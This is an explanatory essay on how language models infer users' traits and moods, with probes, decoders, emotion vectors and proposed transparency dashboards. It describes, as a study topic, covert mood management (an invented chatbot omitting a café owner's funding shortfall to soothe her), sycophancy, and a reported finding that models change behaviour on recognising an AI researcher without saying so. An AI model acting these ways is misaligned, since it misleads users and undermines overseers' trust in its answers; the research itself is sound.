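# How language models estimate users' emotions, and dashboards that show users those estimates

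## What a user model is and what covert mood management means

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. While processing a conversation, a model also estimates the user's age and education, whether they are asking in good faith and, less clearly, how they feel, even if the user never states any of this. These estimates are among the numbers the model computes to produce its answer. They can affect what the user reads, but an ordinary chat window does not show them. Some researchers have therefore proposed dashboards beside the chat that would show users these estimates and let users correct them.

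Mood is harder to estimate than age. It can change between messages, people often don't say what it is, and the system's answer can change it. A system that detects distress can word bad news more kindly, but it can also leave the bad news out.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. The layers produce numbers called activations. The model computes new activations for each text, while its weights are fixed during training and are the same for every user.

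A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people speak of a "residual stream". *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule for the vector *h* at one token after layer ℓ:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

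Each Δ is the contribution of one part of the layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The parts of a language model can pass information between layers and positions only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition. If a user writes "I haven't slept" and, forty words later, asks about a lease, the sleeplessness can influence the first word of the answer only if attention heads read it from the stream at the earlier tokens and add something to the stream where the answer begins. Any estimate of the user that affects the answer therefore passes through numbers that anyone with access to the model's internals can record, though it is much harder to work out which numbers carry the estimate.

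### Why a text predictor estimates the writer

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of mostly human writing, which is called pre-training. Knowing something about the writer makes the prediction easier. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a frustrated customer, who will phrase a reply differently from a satisfied one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes a similar point about web forums, where several people post and each post depends on its writer's goals, style and temperament.

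A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows a simple case of the effect. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small neural network only to predict the next word, using 10,000 of these articles with ten statements each. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on articles the network had not seen. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

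Real writers do not fall into three types, so the 98% is weak evidence of how well a model can estimate what a real person is like. Andreas also describes an experiment with real text and something closer to feeling. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings, and found a single unit inside it whose value predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Setting that unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write glowing or hostile reviews. The unit tracked the attitude a review expressed towards a product, which is not the same as the reviewer's mood.

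To make a chatbot, developers put the model through a further phase called post-training. They give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights so that the Assistant's replies score better with human raters or other judges. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, argue that this phase encourages the model to represent the user, even though it no longer has to predict what the user will write, because replies tailored to the person asking will score higher. The higher scores will partly reflect better help and partly skill at pleasing the rater.

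### The user model

The phrase "user model" is older than chatbots, and interface designers had long explored systems that show people how the software represents them. Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *The System Model and the User Model*, applied the phrase to a representation of the user that a neural network forms without anyone building it in. Their essay grew out of an exchange that Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event, and it recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. Viégas and Martin Wattenberg conjectured that the system had an internal representation of its user that included gender, and that the gender feature had changed during the exchange. They noted that any program with good enough statistics about Portuguese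 would make the same switch, and they called their argument "tentative and untested". A year later, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, reported a user model in the activations of an open chatbot. They examined demographic attributes, not mood.

A user model is the information about the current user that a language model holds in its activations and can use when it answers. Choi and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model answers in euros, and if the same user asks for "the capital", it answers Paris. A representation of nationality counts as part of the user model if it matches this pattern of answers and if changing it changes the answers. The representation need not be true, since the model will still quote euros if the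 user is a Canadian on holiday. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the user model as who the model takes the user to be.

The mood estimate is the part of the user model that concerns how the user feels. It may be less stable than the user model as a whole. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 reflect whichever emotion is relevant at the current token and do not, by themselves, track one person's state over time. Holmov and colleagues included "perceived emotional state" among the 13 user attributes they extracted from three small open models, with six possible values: neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. The list omits "anxious", so an anxious user would presumably be classified as stressed. When the researchers averaged over all conversations to find the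 models' default user, they got an emotionally neutral, middle-income European man, though the models' confidence in most of these defaults was low.

People easily mistake several other things for a user model, and the most familiar is stored memory. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. An OpenAI post on how this feature has developed gives "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday" as the kind of fact it must keep up to date. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, although OpenAI warns that the summary may not include every detail the memory can draw on. These memories are text, and they become part of the user model only when the language model processes them along with the rest of the conversation. Deleting one does not change an estimate that the model forms from the user's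 wording in the current conversation.

Companies also run classifiers separate from the language model. Anthropic's post on protecting users' well-being describes a small AI model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and triggers a banner with helplines. OpenAI uses another classifier to guess whether an account belongs to a minor, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age and hours of activity among the inputs. The language model writing the answer may never receive these signals. Its activations could represent the user as an adult even when the classifier has flagged a minor. A company could therefore show users every classifier score it holds without revealing anything about why the chatbot answered as it did.

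The simplest way to find out what a chatbot has inferred about you is to ask it, and the reply is some evidence. Choi and colleagues compared such replies with the output of a decoder, a second model that they trained to describe the first one's activations in words. On real conversations with a small Llama model, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, slightly more often than direct questioning did (56%). More worryingly, an inference about the user can change a model's answer without appearing in anything the model writes. In *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave chatbots identical tasks under different user names. When the apparent user was a well-known AI researcher, most of the 24 models reported less confidence in their own behaviour, and the newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their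 written reasoning. The average shifts were small, and the study concerned identity, not emotion. Asking about mood has an extra difficulty, because a chatbot that tends to soothe anxious people may also give a soothing answer to "Do I seem anxious to you?"

### Manner and substance: the business plan

In an invented case, a woman with $30,000 in savings plans to quit her job on Friday and open a café. Her business plan shows the café losing $6,000 a month at first and making its first profit in month ten. She pastes the plan into a chatbot, adds that she has barely slept and feels sick with nerves, and asks whether the plan is sound. It isn't, because her savings would run out after five months.

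One possible answer acknowledges that nerves are normal before a step like this and praises the menu and the location, which deserve it. It then explains that her savings will run out five months before the café breaks even, so she should find more funding before she resigns. Another possible answer starts with the same reassurance and praise, then encourages her to trust her preparation. Each sentence in the second answer may be true, but it never mentions the savings.

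The gentle answer changes only how the news is delivered, while the comforting one changes the substance, because she will resign on Friday without knowing something she asked about. Covert mood management means changing the substance of an answer to produce or keep a mood in the user, without saying so. If the chatbot had written "there is a problem with the money, but you sound exhausted, so let's go through it tomorrow", it would have held back substance for the sake of her mood, but openly, and she could have insisted on hearing it at once. Manner and substance are not always this easy to separate. A warning in the ninth paragraph, after eight of praise, is technically part of the answer, but the user is likely to miss it. Choi and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that personalised behaviour is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. The café owner would very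 likely endorse the kind opening, but it is hard to imagine her endorsing the silence about her savings.

Her transcript alone isn't enough to tell whether covert mood management took place. A chatbot that failed to do the arithmetic would leave out the same fact and might produce the same text. The omission counts as mood management only if the chatbot's estimate of her mood caused it. If researchers could change that estimate from anxious to calm without changing her message, and the warning about the savings then appeared, the omission would have depended on the estimate. This could happen without any intention to manipulate her; it would be enough that raters during post-training preferred comforting replies when users were worried.

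Covert mood management overlaps with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy, but each can occur without the other. A chatbot that accepts a wrong trivia answer because the user proposed it is sycophantic, even if it isn't trying to manage the user's mood. A chatbot that plays down a medical risk to keep a frightened patient calm is managing the patient's mood, but it may not be agreeing with or praising the patient.

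In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked language models to state their assumptions about the people behind various prompts. For requests for personal advice and accounts of conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the replies was "seeking validation". For a sample of everyday chatbot use, the common phrases mostly concerned creative writing. These are assumptions about what a person wants, not what the person feels. The café owner's anxiety may be why she wants someone to check her figures. A model could estimate her mood correctly but wrongly assume that she wanted reassurance, and so leave out the warning. A display that read "user is anxious, 70%" would then be accurate, but it would not show the wrong assumption that led the model to omit the warning.

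### What has to go right for a dashboard to help

Choi and colleagues hope that showing the user model will let users and developers detect unwanted behaviour and steer away from it. For mood, that hope depends on several steps. The system forms an internal estimate of the user's feelings from the user's words, and the estimate alters the answer. A display shows the estimate beside the answer, the user reacts to it, and the system's behaviour changes as a result.

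The hope fails if any step in the chain fails. The café owner might hide her nerves so well that the model doesn't detect them, or the model might pick up the panic of a business partner she quotes. It might estimate her mood correctly but omit the warning anyway, as it would have for a cheerful user, so the display would show her a correct estimate that didn't affect the answer. The display might read activations that only record the word "nerves" in her message, while the estimate that shapes the reply is held in other activations. Even if all these steps work, she might see "anxious, 70%", feel understood, and trust the answer more. If she does grow suspicious, that helps only if she can act on it, by changing the estimate and getting a fuller answer or by complaining to a company that then retrains the model.

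A process with five moderately reliable steps is not very reliable overall. If each step worked four times in five, independently of the others, the whole process would work about one time in three. These figures are hypothetical, and the steps are surely not independent, but the example illustrates why a good result at one step, such as an accurate reading of the user's mood, does not show that the other steps work.

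## Reading a user's attributes from a model's activations

### Training a linear probe

The usual way to look for an estimate of the user inside a language model is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from the model's activations. The model itself stays unchanged. A researcher who wants a probe for gender starts with conversations labelled with the user's gender, feeds each one to the model, and records the residual stream at one token and one layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model that several of the studies below use, the record is a list of 3,072 numbers. Call it *x*. The probe is a second list of the same length, *θ*, with one weight for each activation. It gives a probability *p* that the user is, say, male:

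$$p = \sigma(x\cdot\theta), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The dot product *x·θ* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logit, which can be any number. The function σ converts the logit to a probability between 0 and 1, and a logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. If there were only two activations, *x* = (2, −1), and the weights were *θ* = (1.5, 0.5), the logit would be 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the probability about 0.92.

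Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. This method, logistic regression, penalises confident errors most. With thousands of weights, a probe can easily fit accidental patterns in its training conversations, so the researcher tests it on conversations left out of training. The share it classifies correctly is its held-out accuracy. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network could learn to compute the user's gender from other information in the activations, whereas a weighted sum succeeds only if the model's activations for men and women already fall on different sides of a flat boundary.

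An attribute with more than two values needs several probes. For four age groups, a researcher can train one probe to tell children from everyone else, another to tell adolescents from everyone else, and so on. The researcher then picks the group with the highest probability. The four probabilities come from separate probes, so they don't necessarily add up to 100%.

Most later work on user attributes follows the 2024 dashboard paper by Chen and colleagues, who applied this recipe to LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They lacked a large collection of real chats with labelled users, so they had chatbots play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After each conversation they appended an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. They then trained one-versus-rest probes on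 these activations. The best held-out accuracy for each attribute was between 0.94 and 0.98.

The word after the unfinished sentence should be an age, which leads the attention heads to collect whatever the earlier tokens reveal about age and add it to the stream where the probe reads. This is also the most debatable part of the method, because the estimate the model forms when a sentence calls for an age may not be the one it forms while answering a question about pasta. Choi and colleagues instead trained their probes on the five tokens just before the chatbot's reply, and some studies average over the whole message. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, note that the choice of component "varies widely" in work that infers things about authors, so two studies that both probe for gender may be using quite different activations.

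The method's dependence on invented users has already led the team to remove one category, non-binary users, from the original dataset. *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering several open models, reports that the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation, among other problems.

### What an accuracy of 98% is worth

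A probe can be right 98% of the time even if the language model doesn't represent the user's attributes. For example, if every invented teenager in the data mentions homework, a program that searches for the word "homework" would do just as well without having any model of the user.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran almost exactly this check by training a classifier on the text of the 2024 conversations, using only counts of short runs of characters or words and no language model. Its accuracy was 0.92 to 0.98. The published reading probes had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, all within the margin of error of the classifier's score. The classifier did equally well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation.

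Garg calls the text-only score the floor and the best score that anyone could get from the full input the ceiling. What counts as evidence about the model is the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers:

$$U=\frac{\text{probe score}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}$$

The evidence is more convincing for probes that detect whether a statement is true. A text classifier trained on statements comparing two numbers scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. Published probes scored 0.97 after the same change of topic. With a ceiling of 1, *U* is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. For user attributes, the text classifier already scores close to the ceiling, so probes have little room to improve on it. Garg concludes that the probes' accuracies don't show whether the model represents the user's attributes, because the role-played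 users had written those attributes into the conversation.

The model computes its activations from the text, so they can't hold more information about the user than the text does. The comparison is instead about whether the model has inferred the attribute or merely passed along words from which a probe can infer it. Another of Garg's results suggests a better test. When the text classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so part of what it had learned was one chatbot's habits in playing, say, a wealthy person. A probe that stayed at 0.95 under the same switch would be much stronger evidence that the model infers the attribute than a probe that scored 0.98 on conversations from the same chatbot it was trained on.

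In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) had made a related criticism of the 2024 data. Most of its information about users comes from stereotypes in the chatbot that wrote the conversations, so researchers can't isolate how stereotypes affect the model's estimate. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, the user starts by either stating an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or just saying hello, then makes six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items in these requests are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of some group, such as beer for men.

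They trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information", then applied them later in the conversation. This design is better because the training text, such as "I am a woman", contains nothing about hobbies. In all three models they tested, stereotypical topics still shifted the estimate when the user had stated nothing about the attribute, particularly for gender and race. For some groups this happened even when the user had stated the opposite. In one example, a user introduces himself as a man and asks Gemma 2 about clothing design and similar interests, and the model comes to treat him as a woman.

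To check that the result didn't depend on the probe, they also measured the probability the model gave to each group's name as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is". This method doesn't need a trained classifier, and it showed the same tendency. The activations might still reflect only that clothing design and women often occur together in text, and not a belief about this particular user. I don't expect readings alone to settle that.

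Probes could still mostly detect facts the user had stated as the conversation went on, though this varied by model. When all six topics were neutral, probe accuracy stayed above 90% throughout for Llama 3.1, but accuracy on age fell to 67% by the end for OLMo 2.

Probes trained on explicit statements do much worse on ordinary chats. Holmov and colleagues wrote 15,000 prompts that open with a cue about the user and trained probes on them in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues. They then tested the probes on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, mixed with prompts written to get around safety training. The probes' macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common categories equal weight, was 0.98 or 0.99 on new artificial prompts of the same kind and between 0.39 and 0.43 on the other conversations. Probes trained on those conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on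 them. The drop reflects different labels as well as messier text, because the correct answer for the real conversations was whatever the model itself chose in a multiple-choice question about the user. Even so, a display built on role-played data could be wrong far more often than its published accuracy suggests.

Results for real people with known attributes vary widely. In the 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues trained probes on synthetic chats and tested them on Reddit comments, where the probes matched the writers' self-reported gender 89.5% of the time. The decoder of Choi and colleagues scored 61% on real chatbot conversations. Reddit users may reveal more about themselves than people who ask a chatbot how to pay off a credit card.

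Labels for mood are even less reliable, because a survey can record a user's age but few datasets include how a user felt while typing. A chatbot told to play an anxious user will probably make the anxiety obvious in its wording, and in that case counting words works as well as a probe. Holmov and colleagues avoid invented moods by having the model itself choose the user's mood from a list of six. Their labels therefore record the mood the model would attribute to the user, which may not be the user's actual mood.

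### Which cues move which estimate

*What gives you away*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tests which features of a message affect a probe's reading, something accuracy figures do not show. It uses minimal pairs, which are two messages that differ in a single feature. The author wrote 48 neutral messages about everyday topics such as travel, cooking and money, then edited them one feature at a time to get 520 pairs. The edits included adding an emoji, making the grammar more complex, introducing typos and inserting a fact about the writer. For each pair, the author measured how much the logits changed on five probes for Llama-3.2-3B, covering age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood.

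The table gives the strongest cues for four of the attributes. The z-scores in brackets compare the movement with the movement caused by random edits.

| Attribute | Edits that moved the estimate most | How often an edit changed the predicted category |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Emoji (23.4), self-disclosure (14.2), emotional framing (11.8), slang (8.9) | Emoji: 15%, always from male to female |
| Education | Complex grammar (7.2), self-disclosure (6.8) | Complex grammar: about 17%; typos: 8%; lowercase or no punctuation: 7% |
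| Socioeconomic status | Self-disclosure, price words, slang | Price words: 27%; emoji: 25% |
| Mood | Emotional framing, then emoji and slang | Emoji: 50% |

British spelling and written-out contractions had almost no effect on any predicted attribute. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16.

The mood results should worry anyone who wants to display a mood estimate. Adding a single emoji changed the predicted mood in half of the pairs, and people use emojis out of politeness or habit as well as feeling. According to its author, the probe also only partly separates the user's own emotion from the general tone of the conversation. A cue for one attribute can also change the estimate of another. If the café owner types her question at three in the morning, in lowercase and full of typos, these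 probes might give a lower estimate of her education, although exhaustion better explains her typing.

Copying activations from one message of a pair into the other, layer by layer, shows how an edit reaches the probe. In the early layers, the difference is at the edited words. For emojis and self-disclosure, it has typically reached the final token, where the probe is applied, by about layer 16 of 28. This is consistent with attention heads carrying information forward along the residual stream. An emoji in the middle of a message kept 89% of the effect it had at the end, so closeness to the probe does not explain the result.

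New probes for three larger models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, gave much the same pattern, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original results. All 31 effects that the author compared had the same direction in all three models. The effect sizes differed. For example, the emoji's effect on gender was less than half as large in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as in the original model. The agreement could come partly from shared training conversations, since all of the probes follow the 2024 recipe, but it is still good evidence that the cues are not specific to one small model.

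### When a default passes for a belief

The post's strangest readings are for gender. A neutral message has a logit of about +2.75 on the gender probe (a 0.94 probability that the user is male). "As a dad of three" raises the logit to +5.5 (a probability of 0.996), and "As a mum of three" lowers it to 0 (a probability of 0.50).

On the probability scale this looks absurd, as if "dad" counted for almost nothing and "mum" left the matter open. The logits make more sense of it:

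$$\text{dad: } 2.75+2.75=5.5 \qquad\qquad \text{mum: } 2.75-2.75=0$$

Both phrases move the estimate by the same amount in opposite directions. Their results differ because the estimate starts at odds of nearly 16 to 1 in favour of a man, before the user has revealed anything. A display that showed "male, 94%" after a question about pasta would appear to report a confident inference, when it would only be showing the default.

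The starting point also explains why emojis so rarely change the predicted gender even though they have the largest effect. An emoji moves the logit by 0.62 on average. For a typical neutral message, a shift of that size lowers the probability of "male" from 0.94 to 0.89, and a user who sees only the category would notice no change. If the logit started at +0.4, the same shift would lower it to −0.22 and switch the label from male to female, although the probability of "male" would fall only from 0.60 to 0.45.

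Some errors have a different cause. The probe scores "My husband and I" as 0.97 male, slightly higher than "My wife and I" at 0.95, but it classifies "I have a husband" as female. After some further tests, the author attributes this to the way the probe tends to assign the user the gender of any person mentioned, depending on the phrasing.

A commenter on the post asked whether the male default came from the model or only from the probe. The author replied that the probe's training data contained equal numbers of men and women, and that the model, when asked outright after one neutral message, answered "male" 78% of the time, against 85% for the probe. The model's answers are decent evidence that it defaults to male too. The balanced training data are weaker evidence, because a probe trained only on users playing a man or a woman has to classify a neutral message as one or the other, and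 the result may have little to do with the model's own estimate. The "no information" class that Neplenbroek and colleagues used gives the probe a third option for such messages.

Defaults also depend on how the researcher measures them. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. Models of the same family thus seem to default to a male user under one method and a female user under another, and it is doubtful that either result reflects the model's belief about the user.

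Even when a reading responds to the user, much of the signal may be common to all users. Holmov and colleagues compressed each model's activations into a short vector describing the user, and found that the vectors for different users pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity to the centre of 0.89 to 0.92 (1 means an identical direction). They estimated that only about 20% of the representation was specific to the individual. For an interface, the change from the default is probably more informative than the reading itself.

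### Readouts in words

A probe measures only the attribute it was trained to detect. Someone has to choose that attribute in advance, such as anxiety, then collect examples and train a classifier. With a decoder, people can ask ordinary-language questions about the activations, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

Choi and colleagues, who work at the non-profit Transluce, built their decoder with a framework called LatentQA. Their main innovation was to train it on labels for what the model assumes about the user, including wrong assumptions, instead of the user's true attributes. A probe trained on true attributes may detect them in activations that play no part in the model's assumptions. Choi and colleagues define a model's "revealed belief" by its answers to follow-up questions that depend on the attribute, and they use another language model to judge what each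 answer assumes. For example, if a chatbot tells the user to renew a driving licence at an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

To get training data, the researchers chose 80 attributes and paired hidden instructions about the user with questions where the attribute matters. In one pair, the instruction includes the fact that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers kept a pair only if the model's answer revealed the intended attribute, which left 78,964 examples for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 109,514 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

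The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. During training, it receives the activations in place of a row of question marks, followed by a question about the user, and learns to answer it correctly. The activations come only from the user's question about calories, not from the hidden instruction. The decoder can therefore answer correctly only if the model carried the information about exercise into its processing of the question, or if the decoder guesses well.

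The team tested the decoder on three kinds of material, each further from the training data. The first was six attributes left out of training, including gender, age group and marital status. The second was synthetic self-descriptions in a different format. The team kept only those from which the model inferred the intended attribute, about 2,600 for each model. The third was PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations with survey data about the users. On unfamiliar attributes, the decoder mostly did at least as well as asking the model in free form. When the format changed, it beat probes trained on the same synthetic data, which matters for a dashboard because real users don't write in the format of a training set.

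On PRISM, the decoder for the smaller model matched the model's revealed belief about gender in 73% of conversations, compared with 61% for the users' actual gender. A linear probe trained on the actual genders predicted the revealed beliefs less well. The gap is consistent with the decoder picking up the model's assumptions and not just the text. The evidence is narrow, however. Choi and colleagues could find follow-up questions that did not themselves strongly bias the answer only for gender in the smaller model, and none of the attributes in these three tests was a mood.

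Transluce has released the trained decoders, so other researchers can run them on the same open models. A newer design reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts before the decoder receives any question. Because the same list must work for many different questions and a person can inspect it, this design offers some protection against the decoder producing plausible answers that the activations don't support.

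Holmov and colleagues used another method, which they call Belief Self-Distillation, to read the model's own assumptions about the user. One copy of a model reads a conversation, and a small trained component compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second copy receives those numbers and a multiple-choice question about the user, but not the conversation. Training adjusts the compression until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the full conversation. The method needs no human labels, but it covers only the 13 attributes the researchers chose to ask about.

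### What models report when asked

Simply asking the model is easier than using decoders or probes, and it works well on some tasks. *Language Models Model Us*, an earlier LessWrong post, reports that GPT-3.5 could guess the gender of a text's author with 80–90% accuracy.

Larger and more carefully trained models may be less likely to state a user's attributes when asked. On PRISM, the decoder for the 70-billion-parameter Llama correctly identified the user's gender 47% of the time. When Choi and colleagues asked the model itself, it answered correctly 26% of the time on open-ended questions and 6% on multiple-choice questions. The smaller model had answered such questions much better, although it did worse on gender than on less controversial attributes. Safety training has probably taught the larger model to decline these questions, rather than leaving it with less information about the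 user. Neplenbroek and colleagues similarly found that some models would not state a user's demographic group even though their activations still encoded what the user had told them a few messages earlier.

In a small experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, probes predicted users' age groups well, but the model itself mostly failed to report them. The experimenter trained the probes on the 2024 conversations, then asked the model which of four age groups the user belonged to. It answered "child" for nearly everybody. It also did poorly when asked to include a code word that stood for the right age group. Both kinds of answer improved when the experimenter steered the model towards the user's true age group by adding a chosen vector to its activations. The age information could therefore influence the model's answers, but without steering it mostly didn't. The conversations were synthetic and their wording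 revealed the user's age, so the probes' success may exaggerate how much the model had inferred.

The same experiment tested how quickly an estimate changes when a different person takes over. In 48 invented conversations, the user changed after the second message, for instance from a child asking about dinosaurs to the child's mother. If the new user announced the change, the probe switched almost at once. If not, it took up to two further exchanges on average, depending on the new user's age group. This is encouraging for tracking mood, which can change quickly, but a probe that responded only to the topic of the latest message would also have switched quickly. Ruling this out would require conversations in which the topic changes but the user doesn't, such as one where the same adult starts asking about dinosaurs.

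Self-reports are still useful because they are easy to collect, they work on closed models whose activations outsiders cannot record, and a disagreement between a self-report and a probe is informative. They are weakest as explanations. Chen and colleagues decided not to rely on them because language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer.

### Decodable and used

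Even if a probe beats a text classifier, works on real conversations and has a category for "don't know", it shows only that the activations contain information about the user. That information may not affect the model's answer.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on prompts written in two linguistic styles associated with gender, some of them signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could tell from the activations whether the name was male or female with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The names had no effect on the model's answers, but the writing style, which probes detected much more easily, did. A dashboard that displayed only the probe's reading of the name would have shown users information that was present in the activations but didn't affect the answers, and it would have left out the style.

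Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's answers change too. Choi and colleagues did this with two decoders, one that reads the residual stream at a single middle layer and one that reads it at every layer. They adjusted the model's activations step by step until the decoder's output changed to a different gender or country for the user. The two decoders read these attributes about equally well. The model's answers usually changed to match when the researchers used the decoder that reads every layer, but mostly still fit the original user when they used the single-layer decoder.

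That result matters a lot for interfaces. The single-layer decoder read attributes accurately by every measure, but a user who corrected an estimate through it would have seen the display change and still received much the same answer as before.

Choi and colleagues also tried edits that did not depend on their decoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a method for tracing an output back to individual neurons. In its tests on user attributes, a user might mention a love of lifting heavy weights and ask for a Wikipedia-style fact box about themselves. The method then looks for the neurons that lead the model to fill in "Male". Some of these neurons are mundane, such as one in the first layer that responds to the word "gender" in the fact box. Choi and colleagues used this method to pick out 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea.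 Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to assume the user was French. The decoder's reports of a French user rose along with the model's answers, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. The single-layer version did as well as the other on these edits.

If a decoder tracks changes made by an independent method, that is better evidence that it works than any accuracy score in this field. So far, such evidence exists only for a handful of nationalities in one 8-billion-parameter model, and none of these studies has run the equivalent test for a user's mood.

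## How models represent emotion, and whose emotion it is

Most research on emotion inside language models studies how they represent emotion concepts, such as fear or pride, in any text they read or write, rather than how to measure a user's mood. Developers could use the same representations to display how a user seems to feel. But a high reading for "afraid" could mean that the user is afraid, that the chatbot is about to sound worried, or that the conversation has turned to a frightening subject, even though the user isn't afraid and the chatbot won't sound worried.

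### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

The most detailed work is by Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for emotion vectors, directions in activation space that each correspond to one emotion concept. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a harsh restaurant review. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the "nervous" stories show nervousness through details such as sweaty palms and pounding hearts.

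The researchers recorded the residual stream for each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions:

$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for emotion *e*, and $v_e$ is the first version of its vector. The subtraction removes what all the stories share, such as being short pieces of English fiction. To remove variation unrelated to emotion, the researchers then generated emotionless dialogues and found the directions in which their activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half of the variation, and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them.

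For example, if the averages of two activations for three emotions are (5, 2), (1, 2) and (3, 5), the overall average is (3, 3), and the vector for the first emotion is (5, 2) − (3, 3) = (2, −1). If the emotionless dialogues vary only in the second activation, the last step sets the second number to zero, leaving (2, 0).

The researchers measured an emotion in new text by how strongly the activations at a token pointed along that emotion's vector, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. This resembles the linear probes for age and gender, but the emotion vectors come from characters in invented stories rather than conversations with labelled users, so they weren't built to read a user's mood.

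The emotion vectors respond to real text in sensible ways. In a large collection of documents and chats, each vector that Sofroniew and colleagues illustrate responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion. The researchers also wrote 12 messages that imply a feeling without naming it, and took readings at the last token before Claude's reply. A message about a dog's death raised "sad", and one about a break-in raised "afraid". All 12 messages also raised "loving", though someone hiding from a burglar is unlikely to feel loving. The researchers connect this reading with Claude's tendency to answer with empathy, so part of the signal seems to reflect Claude's coming reply rather than the user's emotion.

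### A map of emotions and a test with Tylenol

Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety or joy and excitement, point in similar directions, while those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), and both dimensions appear among Claude's vectors. The main axis of variation runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism and accounts for 26% of the differences between the vectors. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on this axis correlated with the ratings of pleasantness at r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The second axis accounts for 15% of the differences and correlated with human ratings of arousal at r = 0.66.

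Sofroniew and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, and they expect that a much simpler program for comparing texts might find the same structure in the stories, or even in the emotion words alone. A model that places "furious" near "angry" may still be unable to tell how a particular person feels.

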